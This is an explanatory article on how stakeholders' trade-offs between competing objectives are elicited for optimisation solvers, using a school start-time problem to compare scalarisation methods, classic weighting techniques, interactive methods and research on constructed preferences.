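# Eliciting Trade-offs Between Competing Objectives Through Conversation With an Optimiser

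## What is a trade-off between objectives, and why is it hard to tell an optimiser about one?

Mathematical optimisation uses algorithms to search for the best choice among those a problem's rules allow. Delivery companies use it to plan routes, and school districts use it to draw up timetables. The software that does the searching, called a solver, needs an exact statement of what makes one choice better than another. That statement is short when only one quantity matters, such as cost. But most decisions involve several quantities that conflict, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for a gain in another. This rate of exchange is a trade-off, and the field that deals with such problems is multi-objective optimisation.

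A stakeholder, someone who is affected by the decision or responsible for it, has to settle the trade-off. Much of the literature calls this person the "decision-maker". Few stakeholders know any optimisation, so specialists have traditionally acted as intermediaries between them and the solver, holding meetings, building prototypes and revising the mathematics. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to give part of that job to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A conversational optimiser is a language model connected to a solver. It takes requests in ordinary language, and returns and explains solutions.

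### Ten schools and three start times

A small scheduling problem illustrates the difficulty. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) adapted it from a real redesign of school start times in San Francisco to test conversational optimisers. It covers ten schools, from pre-kindergartens to high schools, and 5,857 students who rely on district transport. The schools currently start at six different times between 8:00 and 9:30, and each must move to one of three standard times (7:50, 8:40 or 9:30). That makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible schedules, which a computer can check in moments but which are too many for a parent to read through.

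An objective is a measurable quantity to make larger or smaller. The school problem has two district-wide objectives, both to be minimised. Peak load is the largest number of students who start at the same time. It stands in for transport costs, because a district needs more buses when many students travel at once. Average change is the mean number of minutes by which the ten schools' start times change, and it stands in for disruption to families and staff. The average ignores school size, so the Transition Training Center, with five riders, counts as much as Galileo High School, with 1,851. Stakeholders also have wishes about individual schools, usually their own.

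In mathematical form, let x(q,t) equal 1 if school q starts at time t, and 0 otherwise. The only hard rule is that each school gets exactly one time, so for every school the three values of x(q,t) add up to 1. Any schedule that obeys the rule is a feasible solution. Write e(q) for the number of students at school q and c(q) for the minutes by which its start time changes. Then:

Peak load: L = the largest, over the three times t, of Σ e(q)·x(q,t), summed over schools

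Average change: C = (1/10) Σ c(q), summed over schools

A stakeholder who could put every preference into numbers would ask the solver to

minimise αL + βC − Σ γ(q,t)·x(q,t), summed over schools and times.

Here α says how much peak load matters, β how much disruption matters, and γ(q,t) how much the stakeholder likes school q starting at time t. The definitions of L and C contain a maximum and absolute values, which a linear solver cannot handle directly. Drossman and colleagues replace these with inequalities that require L to be at least as large as the load at each of the three times, and c(q) to be at least as large as the change in either direction. Because the solver minimises both quantities, they end up equal to their true values. This mathematics is routine, but it is hard to obtain the 32 numbers the formula needs, which are two weights and thirty school-by-time preferences. Only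 the stakeholder could supply them, and even the stakeholder may not have them.

### Which schedules deserve a look

Some solutions can be compared without knowing anyone's preferences. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives the standard definition of dominance. For objectives f₁, …, fₘ that should all be small, solution x dominates solution y if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every objective and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one. For example, Balboa High School now starts at 8:15, so moving it to 7:50 or to 8:40, both permitted times, changes its start time by 25 minutes. In the schedule that disrupts schools least, putting Balboa at 8:40 gives a peak of 2,565 students. Putting it at 7:50 instead, alongside Galileo, raises the peak to 3,791 with no gain in stability. The 7:50 option is therefore dominated, and nobody who cares only about the two district-wide objectives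 would choose it.

A Pareto-optimal solution is a feasible solution that no other dominates, so improving it on one objective means getting worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that these solutions reach. The front for the two district-wide objectives has only four points, which can be worked out from the enrolments and current start times that Drossman and colleagues publish.

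| Schedule | Peak load (students) | Average change (minutes) | A timetable that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,565 | 8.5 | Galileo High and Everett Middle at 7:50; Balboa High and Lick Middle at 8:40 |
| B | 2,453 | 11.5 | As A, but the two high schools swap times |
| C | 2,322 | 14.5 | As A, but the two middle schools swap times |
| D | 1,987 | 16.5 | As B, but Lick Middle moves to 9:30 |

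Schedule B has 112 fewer students at the peak than schedule A, but its average change is three minutes longer, so neither dominates the other. Computation alone cannot determine which is better, because that depends on the stakeholder's utility function, a rule U that gives each solution a number for how much that person likes it. U can take any form, including a weighted sum like the one above or a set of thresholds. For example, a transport coordinator might be content with any schedule that keeps the peak under 2,500 and the average change under 12 minutes. Of the four schedules, only B meets both thresholds.

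### Four ways to make several objectives into one

A solver of the usual kind minimises one number, so somebody has to turn the several objectives into a single problem. This step is scalarisation. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, describes four common forms as part of a conversational optimiser for the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. For objectives that should all be small, they look like this:

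| Scalarisation | Problem for the solver | What somebody must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Minimise w₁f₁(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x) | A positive weight w for each objective |
| Limit (epsilon-constraint) | Minimise f₁(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ εᵢ for every other objective | The objective to minimise, and a limit ε for each of the others |
| Target point (achievement scalarising function) | Minimise the largest of the terms wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − rᵢ), plus ρ Σ wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) | A target r and a weight w for each objective; ρ is a tiny positive constant |
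| Lexicographic priority | Minimise f₁(x); then minimise f₂(x) among the solutions that keep f₁ at its minimum; and so on | An order of importance |

Each method requires a different kind of statement. A limit corresponds to a sentence such as "no more than 12 minutes of change on average". With that limit in place, minimising the peak returns schedule B. With a looser limit, the plain method can return a schedule that is worse than it needs to be. If the average change can be as high as 25 minutes, the lowest possible peak is 1,987 students. Schedule D achieves this, but so does a version of D that also moves the Transition Training Center's five students from 7:50 to 9:30, which raises the average change to 24.5 minutes and helps nobody. A solver that minimises only the peak may return either. To fix this, Ceyhan adds the other objectives to the sum with very small weights, so that they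 break ties.

With a target point, the stakeholder names the values they want, and the solver looks for the solution whose worst shortfall is smallest. Suppose the target is 2,450 students and 11 minutes, with load counted in hundreds and equal weights. Schedule A misses the load target by 1.15 (115 students). Schedule B misses the load target by 0.03 (3 students) and the change target by 0.5 minutes, so its worst shortfall is 0.5. C and D miss the change target by 3.5 and 5.5 minutes, so the solver chooses B. If some schedule beats the target on both objectives, the solver uses the same formula to keep improving past it.

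Lexicographic priority is the crudest of the four. Putting stability first gives A and putting peak load first gives D, and these are the only possible orders with two objectives. It suits someone who literally means that one objective comes before everything else. If that objective is stability, no reduction in peak load, however large, would justify one more minute of average change.

### Why a weighted sum can never return schedule B

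The weighted sum is the simplest and most common scalarisation, according to *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026). If every weight is positive, the solution with the lowest sum is always Pareto-optimal, because any solution that dominated it would be no worse in any term and better in at least one, and so would have a lower sum. However, some Pareto-optimal solutions cannot be found with any choice of weights.

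If we count load in hundreds of students, as Drossman and colleagues do, and fix the disruption weight at 1, moving from A to B lowers the load term by 1.12 and raises the change term by 3. The two schedules tie when the load weight is 3 / 1.12, or about 2.7. At that weight both score about 77 and D scores about 70, so the solver returns D to someone with exactly this trade-off between A and B. As the load weight rises from zero, the solver returns A until about 1.4 and D above that, so it never returns B or C.

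The reason is that a minute of change reduces the peak by a different amount at each step. Going from A to B takes three minutes of change and leaves 112 fewer students at the peak, a reduction of about 37 students a minute. The rate is 44 students a minute from B to C and 168 from C to D. A weighted sum assumes that the stakeholder requires the same minimum rate throughout, so anybody who accepts the step from A to B must also accept the later steps, which have higher rates.

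On a graph with load along one axis and change along the other, minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the origin until it last touches a feasible point. That point must be on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. B lies inside that edge. The straight line from A to D reaches a peak of 2,453 students at about 10 minutes of change, less than B's 11.5. If schedules could be blended, a mixture of roughly four parts A to one part D would dominate B. But each school in this model has one start time, so no such mixture exists, and B is the best anyone can do at that level of change.

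Points on the edge of the hull are called supported, and other Pareto-optimal points, like B and C, are called unsupported. Mota, Paquete and Vanderpooten (2025), in *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, state that every supported point is optimal for some set of weights, while an unsupported point is optimal for none. The school problem is not unusual in having unsupported points. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) reports that they can make up most of the Pareto-optimal solutions in problems with whole-number choices. Emmerich and Deutz add that where the front curves inward from the hull, weighted sums tend to return only the extremes, as happens in the school problem.

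A stakeholder with ordinary preferences can like B best. Ceyhan uses a utility function that penalises the squared distance from the ideal point, which combines the best value of each objective taken alone. Here the ideal point is 1,987 students and 8.5 minutes, which no schedule achieves together. Squaring makes an improvement worth more when things are bad than when they are nearly ideal, a common assumption about human preferences. With equal weights, and load again in hundreds, the penalties are 33.4 for A, 30.7 for B, 47.2 for C and 64 for D. This stakeholder therefore prefers B, but no choice of weights in a weighted sum would select it.

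### The units are part of the weight

Even where a weighted sum can reach the right solution, the weights are awkward to ask for because they depend on how each objective is measured, even when the trade-off stays the same. The ratio of 2.7 between A and B applies when load is in hundreds of students and the minutes are averaged over the ten schools. It becomes 0.027 if load is in single students, and 27 if load stays in hundreds but the minutes are summed.

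So an instruction such as "give both equal weight" has no fixed meaning. If load is measured in hundreds of students, equal weights return A, the least disruptive schedule. If it is measured in single students, they return D, the most disruptive of the four. A usual precaution is to rescale each objective so that its best value on the front is 0 and its worst is 1. A and D then tie for best with a score of 1, while B scores 1.18 and C scores 1.33, so a person who asked for an even balance would still get one of the two extremes. Drossman and colleagues illustrate a technically precise request with a school principal who wants load to have twice the weight of stability. But the request doesn't specify whether or how to rescale the objectives, and different choices of scale amount to different ratios.

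To supply the 2.7, a parent would have to know that load is in hundreds and that the average is taken over schools, not students. They would also have to judge how many minutes of change, mostly at schools their children do not attend, would be justified by having a hundred fewer students at the busiest start time. Few parents could do this. Drossman and colleagues observe that people in this position think in sentences, such as that their child's school should not start before 8:30 or that the district should avoid changing too much for everyone else. They also note that stakeholders often find out which trade-offs they can accept only when they see a concrete schedule.

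### Before, after or during the search

Emmerich and Deutz sort the field's methods by which of three points the stakeholder states preferences at. In an a priori method, the stakeholder gives weights, limits or priorities before the solver runs, and gets one solution back. This takes little computing time, but the stakeholder must judge trade-offs before seeing what is possible. If the answer disappoints, the stakeholder can change the numbers and try again, though Ceyhan warns that this may take many resource-intensive rounds and still not produce what the person wanted.

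In an a posteriori method, the solver first finds the whole Pareto front, or a good sample of it, and the stakeholder then picks a solution. Mota and colleagues say that researchers very often assume people cannot express their preferences in advance, which makes this method the natural choice. It would work well for the two district-wide objectives, because the stakeholder would have only four pairs of numbers to compare. It becomes harder as more concerns are added. Drossman and colleagues find roughly 20 distinct solutions worth considering for each school once that school's start time matters too. In Ceyhan's test problems with three objectives, which involve choosing items to fit a limited capacity, the front had 4,928 points on average. A set that large can take a long time to compute and is too long for anyone to read.

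The remaining option is to state preferences during the search. An interactive method shows the stakeholder one or a few solutions and uses their reaction to decide where to search next. The stakeholder never has to inspect the full front or commit to a trade-off before seeing any solutions. Such methods date back to the early 1970s, but they require answers in a set form, such as target levels or a list of which objectives to improve and which to relax.

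A conversational optimiser is an interactive method that doesn't require the stakeholder to answer in a set form. The stakeholder can say that too many children still seem to be arriving at once, and the language model has to translate this into something a solver accepts. It might limit the peak to 2,500 students and minimise average change, which would return schedule B. The stakeholder then sees a timetable with its consequences in students and minutes, and can object to it without knowing what a weight is. The language model now chooses the scalarisation instead of the person, and it can choose badly because all the traps above still apply. When Ceyhan tried such a system on real courier assignments, the user asked three times for the smallest possible delivery delay. Each time the language model produced a weighted sum, with 80 and later 90 per cent of the weight on delay, and it switched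 to lexicographic priority only when the user asked for that method by name. Ceyhan's system therefore shows the scalarisation beside each solution, so that the user can see how the model interpreted the request and correct it.

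## How were trade-offs elicited before language models?

For about half a century, specialists have elicited trade-offs by asking people questions in a fixed form. Decision analysts typically work with a short list of options, such as a few sites for a power plant, and question the stakeholder before scoring any of them. Researchers in interactive optimisation instead ask the stakeholder to react to solutions during the search.

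### Matching two imaginary schedules

Decision analysts usually assume an additive utility function:

U(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Here vᵢ(x) is solution x's score on objective i, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best, and the weights w add up to 1. The formula holds only if a person's preferences over some objectives do not depend on the levels of the others. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) observes that this condition often fails and that analysts seldom check it. Analysts use the additive form anyway because it is simple and gives the weights an intuitive meaning.

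Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the classic way to find the weights in 1976. The analyst describes two imaginary solutions that differ on only two objectives, leaves one number blank, and has the stakeholder fill it in so that both solutions are equally good. Take the transport coordinator in the school problem. One schedule has a peak of 2,565 students and an average change of 8.5 minutes. The other has a peak of only 1,987, and the coordinator must say what average change would make it exactly as good as the first. Suppose the answer is 14.5 minutes. If the rating for average change falls in a straight line from 1 at 8.5 minutes to 0 at 16.5, then 14.5 minutes has a rating of 0.25. Equal utility means that

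w(load)·0 + w(change)·1 = w(load)·1 + w(change)·0.25

so peak load has three-quarters of the weight of average change. Because the weights add up to 1, they are 0.43 and 0.57. With n objectives, n − 1 answers of this kind are enough.

*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) describes trade-off questions as sometimes complex, often difficult to understand and seldom realistic. An online experiment in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) provides some evidence of this difficulty. Its 407 participants, mostly students, each compared three jobs of their own choosing on two to five objectives, such as salary and career prospects. They answered a trade-off question for every pair of objectives, which let the researchers check the answers against one another. Only 36 of 373 people were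 perfectly consistent, and all 36 had given every objective equal weight. Another 35 gave answers that left an objective with no weight. Such a person might say that a job with the highest salary and the worst prospects was no better than a job with the worst of both.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting requires no matching. The stakeholder imagines being stuck with the worst level of every objective and chooses which one to move to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The stakeholder then gives each of the other swings fewer points, according to how much it would be worth by comparison, and the analyst divides by the total. A coordinator whose answers agreed with the trade-off question above would produce this:

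| Objective | Worst level | Best level | Points for the swing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 16.5 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 100 | 0.57 |
| Peak load | 2,565 students | 1,987 students | 75 | 0.43 |

With straight-line ratings, the four Pareto-optimal schedules score 57 (A), 44 (B), 32 (C) and 43 (D) out of 100. These scores are weighted sums in rescaled units, so schedule B can't win whatever the weights are. But the ratings can also be curved. If the coordinator feels that the first improvements matter most, they may rate B's 11.5 minutes at 85 out of 100 and its peak of 2,453 students at 40. B then scores 0.57 × 85 + 0.43 × 40, or about 66, and beats A, which still scores 57. (If the ratings for C are 40 and 65, it scores 51.) Curved ratings can therefore let B win, but the analyst has to ask for them for each objective, in addition to the weights.

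### Importance depends on the range

A swing weight applies only to the range between the two endpoints used to elicit it. If the school board rules out schedule D, the peak can vary by only 243 students instead of 578, and the average change by six minutes instead of eight. The weights then have to change, even though the coordinator's preferences are the same. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the rule for updating them, which is to multiply each weight by the ratio of its new utility range to its old one, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. With straight-line ratings, the 75 points for peak load become 75 × 243/578, or about 32, and the 100 points for average change become 75. The new weights are 0.30 and 0.70.

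A coordinator who repeated that peak load is three-quarters as important as stability would change the trade-off without meaning to. Cutting the peak by 100 students justified about one extra minute of average change under the old range, but would justify nearly two minutes under the new one.

The question "How important is cost?" doesn't specify the range of costs being compared. Cost should get a very different weight when options differ by $200 than when they differ by $20,000, and the answer "very important" doesn't show which difference the person had in mind. People still answer such questions readily, and several experiments suggest that they give much the same answer whatever the range.

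In the first of two experiments by Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 24 psychology students weighted six objectives for choosing an apartment and six for siting a natural gas plant. The researchers changed the range of one objective in each problem, for example from 0–20 break-ins a year to 0–15, and had the students assign the weights again, explicitly instructing them to take ranges into account. Four students could not follow the procedure, and the other 20 produced 40 revised weights. Only 19 of these moved in the right direction, about as many as guessing would give, and only one was correct.

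The correct adjustments in that experiment were small, so the second experiment used a case that required a larger one. Three cars differed only in fuel economy and weight, and an imaginary buyer considered fuel economy twice as important. Then the mileage of every car doubled, from 10–30 miles per gallon to 20–60. This doubled the range of fuel economy, so the ratio of the importance weights should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students who had to decide whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the right answer. Another 35 students read that a change was necessary, and 14 of them made it in the wrong direction.

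In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjusted their weights to attribute ranges less than theory requires with both methods they tested. On their index, which runs from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for full adjustment, the results averaged 0.34, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. The form of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three forms, and Monat gives their index values as 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer's explanation is that people take more account of ranges when the task makes them compare gains on one objective with gains on another.

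Even an index of 0.62 may not prevent a bad choice. Monat gives the example of a buyer who considers price by far the most important feature of a car, with a weight of 0.7, and is choosing between three cars that cost almost the same. The scores below are rescaled so that, on each objective, the worst of the three cars gets 0 and the best gets 10.

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
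| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Score with no adjustment (price weight 0.70) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Score with an index of 0.62 (price weight 0.51) | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Score with full adjustment (price weight 0.18) | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With no adjustment, the buyer gets the worst car of the three to save $200. With the adjustment typical of swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins narrowly. Such reversals happen only when a heavily weighted objective barely varies between the options, and they may be uncommon. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights would have changed the top choice in only 3 of 40 cases.

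Monat proposes keeping people's importance weights and fixing the scales instead, with endpoints from the buyer's own experience, such as the best and worst prices they can imagine paying. Some evidence suggests that people already think this way. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron in 1991, which Monat reviews, the range had no effect on weights. It had a considerable effect in the sixth, which used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew. But fixing the scales doesn't remove the difficulty, because the result then depends on which endpoints the buyer names.

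### Numbers that express only an order

Each participant in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's job experiment used five weighting methods, in random order. All five methods ranked the same job first for 69 per cent of participants, and produced the same full ranking for 56 per cent. So for nearly a third of participants, the form of the question could determine which job ranked first, even though every method was meant to measure the same weights.

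The researchers traced much of the disagreement to the way people use numbers. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, one of the methods, people compare objectives in pairs using phrases from "equally important" to "extremely more important", which software converts into ratios. The software converted "strongly more important" into a ratio of 5 for some participants and 2.33 for others. Both groups chose the phrase about equally often (22 and 18 per cent of the time), so the average ratio between the top two objectives was almost 4 in the first group and a little over 2 in the second. Swing weighting, in which 62 per cent of participants used only multiples of ten, gave the same people ratios of about 1.2 to 1.5. Pöyhönen concludes that people mostly use the numbers to put objectives in order, while the calculations use them as exact ratios.

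This habit would help to explain another problem, the splitting bias, in which an objective gets more weight when it is described in more detail, even though the person cares no more about it. Suppose somebody gives 100 points to cost and 80 to environmental damage, so environmental damage has 44 per cent of the weight. The analyst then replaces environmental damage with water pollution, air pollution and noise. If the person again works down in round numbers, giving 100 to cost and 80, 70 and 60 to the three new items, those items together have 68 per cent of the weight.

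Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) demonstrated the bias in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. Their subjects weighted three main objectives that the researchers had split into three, four, five or six items, and the more detailed parts received significantly more weight under several methods. The bias was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred weights from judgements of whole options. Pöyhönen cautions that group averages can hide what individuals do. In one of her comparisons, an objective's average weight fell from 0.53 to 0.36 when it was split in two and its rival in four, yet one group member's weight for it hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.21. She still found the bias in individuals, though for some of them splitting an objective lowered its weight.

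Training does not reliably stop people from giving a group of objectives more total weight when it is divided into more items. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) describes an attempt to prevent this bias through instruction in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the bias, but nearly all of the local residents showed it, and the total weight of a group grew in proportion to the number of items in it. The result for the residents matters more, because such an analysis is supposed to represent them.

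Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, offer a different explanation, that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. The evidence for this pull towards equal weights is mixed. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* reports an experiment in which 146 students chose a means of public transport, and the pull was weaker with the Analytic Hierarchy Process than with swing weighting. However, Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, found no sign of it in 61 real environmental and energy decisions. They did find that the structure of the list affected the weights. When analysts weighted the main objectives first and their parts afterwards, each part tended to end up with more weight if its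 main objective had few parts than if it had many.

### Reacting to solutions

Interactive methods show the stakeholder real solutions early, which makes some of these questions unnecessary. The methods differ in the feedback they require and in their assumptions about the person giving it.

In STEM, a method from 1971, the solver finds a feasible compromise close to the ideal point. The stakeholder then names an objective that is already good enough and states how far it may worsen, and the solver searches again within that limit. Each round shrinks the set of solutions still under consideration. The stakeholder needs no weights, but must be able to put a number on each concession and should not regret it later.

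The Geoffrion–Dyer–Feinberg method, from 1972, uses trade-off questions about small changes to the current solution. The coordinator might have to say how many seconds of extra average change would exactly offset the benefit of ten fewer students at the peak. A program uses the answers to estimate the direction in which utility rises fastest, and the solver finds a feasible solution in that direction. The stakeholder picks the best point between the current solution and the new one, and the process repeats. The method assumes that the stakeholder has a smooth, fixed utility function and can state exact rates of exchange at every step. It also assumes that small steps are possible, which they are not when a school must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30.

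In the Zionts–Wallenius method, from 1976, the stakeholder mostly compares solutions. The method assumes utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights, and each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. The solver then uses weights that fit all the answers so far to find a solution for the next comparison.

The method can fail for the coordinator with the curved ratings, who likes schedule B best. Asked to choose between A and D, the coordinator picks A. With load measured in hundreds of students, that answer implies that the weight on load is less than about 1.4 times the weight on average change. The solver always returns A in that range, so the search ends there. If the coordinator also saw B, they would prefer it to A, which requires a ratio above about 2.7. A program that assumes a weighted sum would therefore treat the coordinator as inconsistent, even though both answers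 follow from one stable utility function. Zionts and Wallenius designed the method for linear programs, where solutions can be blended and unsupported ones like B do not occur.

Andrzej Wierzbicki's reference point method, from around 1980, assumes much less. The stakeholder names a target for each objective, and the solver applies the target-point scalarisation. In a common version, the stakeholder sees several solutions, one more than the number of objectives, and then revises the targets. The targets need not be achievable, and the stakeholder can change them freely between rounds. Ceyhan notes that people often find target levels easier to interpret than abstract weights. Stakeholders still have to supply a number for every objective, and early on they may have little idea which numbers are realistic.

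NIMBUS, which Kaisa Miettinen and Marko Mäkelä developed and which Ceyhan later used as a benchmark for a conversational optimiser, relies on sorting. The stakeholder looks at the current solution and puts each objective into one of five classes:

- improve it as far as possible
- improve it to a stated level
- keep it at least as good as it is
- let it worsen, but only to a stated limit
- let it change freely

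*A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) states that a valid classification must have at least one objective in the first two classes and at least one in the last two. Some objective must be allowed to worsen because every solution shown is Pareto-optimal. The solver then improves the objectives in the first two classes, subject to the limits and without letting any objective in the first three classes become worse than it is now.

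Suppose the coordinator first sees schedule C, with a peak of 2,322 students and an average change of 14.5 minutes. The coordinator wants to reduce the average change to 12 minutes and would accept a peak of up to 2,500. The solver returns B, which has the smallest average change, 11.5 minutes, of the schedules within that limit. To explore the alternative, the coordinator can then ask for a lower peak and let the average change rise to 15 minutes. That leads back to C, and the coordinator settles on B, a schedule that no weighted sum can return, after two classifications and without stating a weight. The search stops because the coordinator is satisfied, which doesn't prove that B is the best choice.

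NAUTILUS, from 2010, avoids asking the stakeholder to give anything up. It starts from a deliberately bad point that combines the worst value of each objective on the Pareto front. In the school problem, this would be a peak of 2,565 students and an average change of 16.5 minutes. Each step improves all the objectives at once, and the stakeholder chooses the direction. The stakeholder still makes a trade-off, because each step puts some solutions out of reach. For example, once the coordinator has moved to 2,500 students and 13 minutes, B is the only one of the four schedules that is at least as good on both objectives.

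### Effort and satisfaction among users

Researchers have compared interactive methods with human users since the 1970s, but many didn't report the exact questions they asked, so nobody can repeat their experiments with newer methods. In a more recent and unusually detailed experiment at the University of Málaga, 164 economics students worked on a problem with economic, environmental and social objectives. Each student used one method: 64 used E-NAUTILUS, a version of NAUTILUS in which the user picks from a few points at each step, 44 used NIMBUS and 56 used the reference point method. They then rated the experience, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

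E-NAUTILUS felt the easiest to use. Its users rated the effort of finding a final solution at 3.84 on average, compared with 4.60 for the reference point method. They also found the process less tiring, even though it took them about 16 minutes, against 14 for the other two methods. NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final solution and the most likely to feel that the method had responded to their preferences, but they also reported the most frustration. The reference point method, where students had to supply a full set of targets each time, came last on most of these measures.

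The ratings show how the students felt about their solutions, but the researchers had no independent measure of each student's utility, so they could not tell how good the solutions were. The students also had more help than most stakeholders would. They had studied multi-objective optimisation, attended a demonstration two weeks earlier and received written material so that they could think about their preferences in advance. Even so, only 7 of the 56 students who used the reference point method, 17 of the 44 who used NIMBUS and 26 of the 64 who used E-NAUTILUS described their final solution as similar to the one they had imagined at the start. Several explained that they had not realised how strongly the economic and environmental objectives conflicted.

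## Why do people leave preferences unstated, and can the procedure shape them?

The Málaga students could hardly have included in an opening request what they learned only along the way. An unstated preference is one that affects which solution a person would choose but is missing from their opening request. It can be missing for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Why the preference is missing | Example from the school problem | What can bring it out |
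|---|---|---|
| The person holds it but did not think to mention it | A parent's older child walks the younger one to school, which the current times happen to allow | A question about it, or a proposal that breaks it |
| The person cannot put it into words | A principal feels that a timetable is too much upheaval but cannot say how many minutes would be acceptable | Schedules to compare |
| The person withholds it on purpose | A teacher wants a late start for private reasons and talks about pupils' sleep | Nothing reliably, though unexplained rejections are a clue |
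| The person has not formed it yet | A coordinator has never had to weigh peak load against disruption | A concrete proposal to react to |

Asking works well when a person already holds a preference and can express it, and the system knows what to ask. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) assumes that people save effort by mentioning a preference only when they expect it to change the result. In its example, a laptop buyer asks for a low price and a long battery life. The best matches all weigh about three kilograms, so the buyer sees no sign that lighter machines exist and never mentions weight.

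Questions can also put a false preference into the model. Viappiani and colleagues describe a student who wants unfurnished housing and doesn't care whether it is a room, a studio or an apartment. If the system asks which type she prefers, she may answer "an apartment", because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. Ralph Keeney called this a means objective, something a person asks for because they believe it leads to what they really want. A solver would treat the answer as a requirement and rule out an unfurnished studio that suits her better.

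Deliberate withholding is harder to study in individuals, and the clearest motive for it arises in groups, where someone can gain by exaggerating a claim. Something similar but milder appears in a 1993 study described in Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), in which people compared an improvement in air quality with a better computer. Forty-one per cent chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this because they thought that a choice calls for reasons and that the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. These people may not have been hiding anything, but a system that asks for justifications may elicit more of the preferences that are easy to justify.

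### Do preferences exist before anyone asks?

Asking a question cannot retrieve a preference that has not formed yet. Such preferences are common, according to the theory of constructed preferences, which Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and others developed from the 1970s onwards. People often work out what they want while answering, and the form of the question affects what they work out. Slovic uses a joke about three baseball umpires to contrast this theory with older views. The umpire who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them" represents the theory, while the other two, who call pitches as they see them and as they are, represent the older views.

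The main evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one such experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and published it in 1973. Participants considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
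| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Participants first chose which bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. Participants chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88 per cent of the time. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87 per cent asked more for the long shot.

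Anyone who sticks to both answers can lose money indefinitely. An experimenter can sell them the long shot at their high price, let them swap it for the safe bet they prefer, buy the safe bet back at their low price, and repeat the cycle. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in earlier studies that some people persisted in this pattern.

The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people making a choice focus more on the odds. Slovic reports that in a later experiment, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to use as the starting point for a price.

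In a similar experiment from 1988 that is more relevant to optimisers, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups answered a matching question, the kind Keeney and Raiffa recommended, by filling in one missing number. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would choose the programme that saved more lives. The researchers suggested that choosing encourages people to pick the option that is better on the most important objective, while matching makes them think about amounts. A conversational optimiser can ask either kind of question, by offering two schedules or by asking for a limit, and the answers may imply very different trade-offs.

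### The case for stable values

Many economists suspected that people have stable preferences and that the experiments measured them badly. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and alternative explanations, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They designed new experiments to address these, and the preference reversals persisted. But two later teams eliminated them in markets where participants repeated the task, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency.

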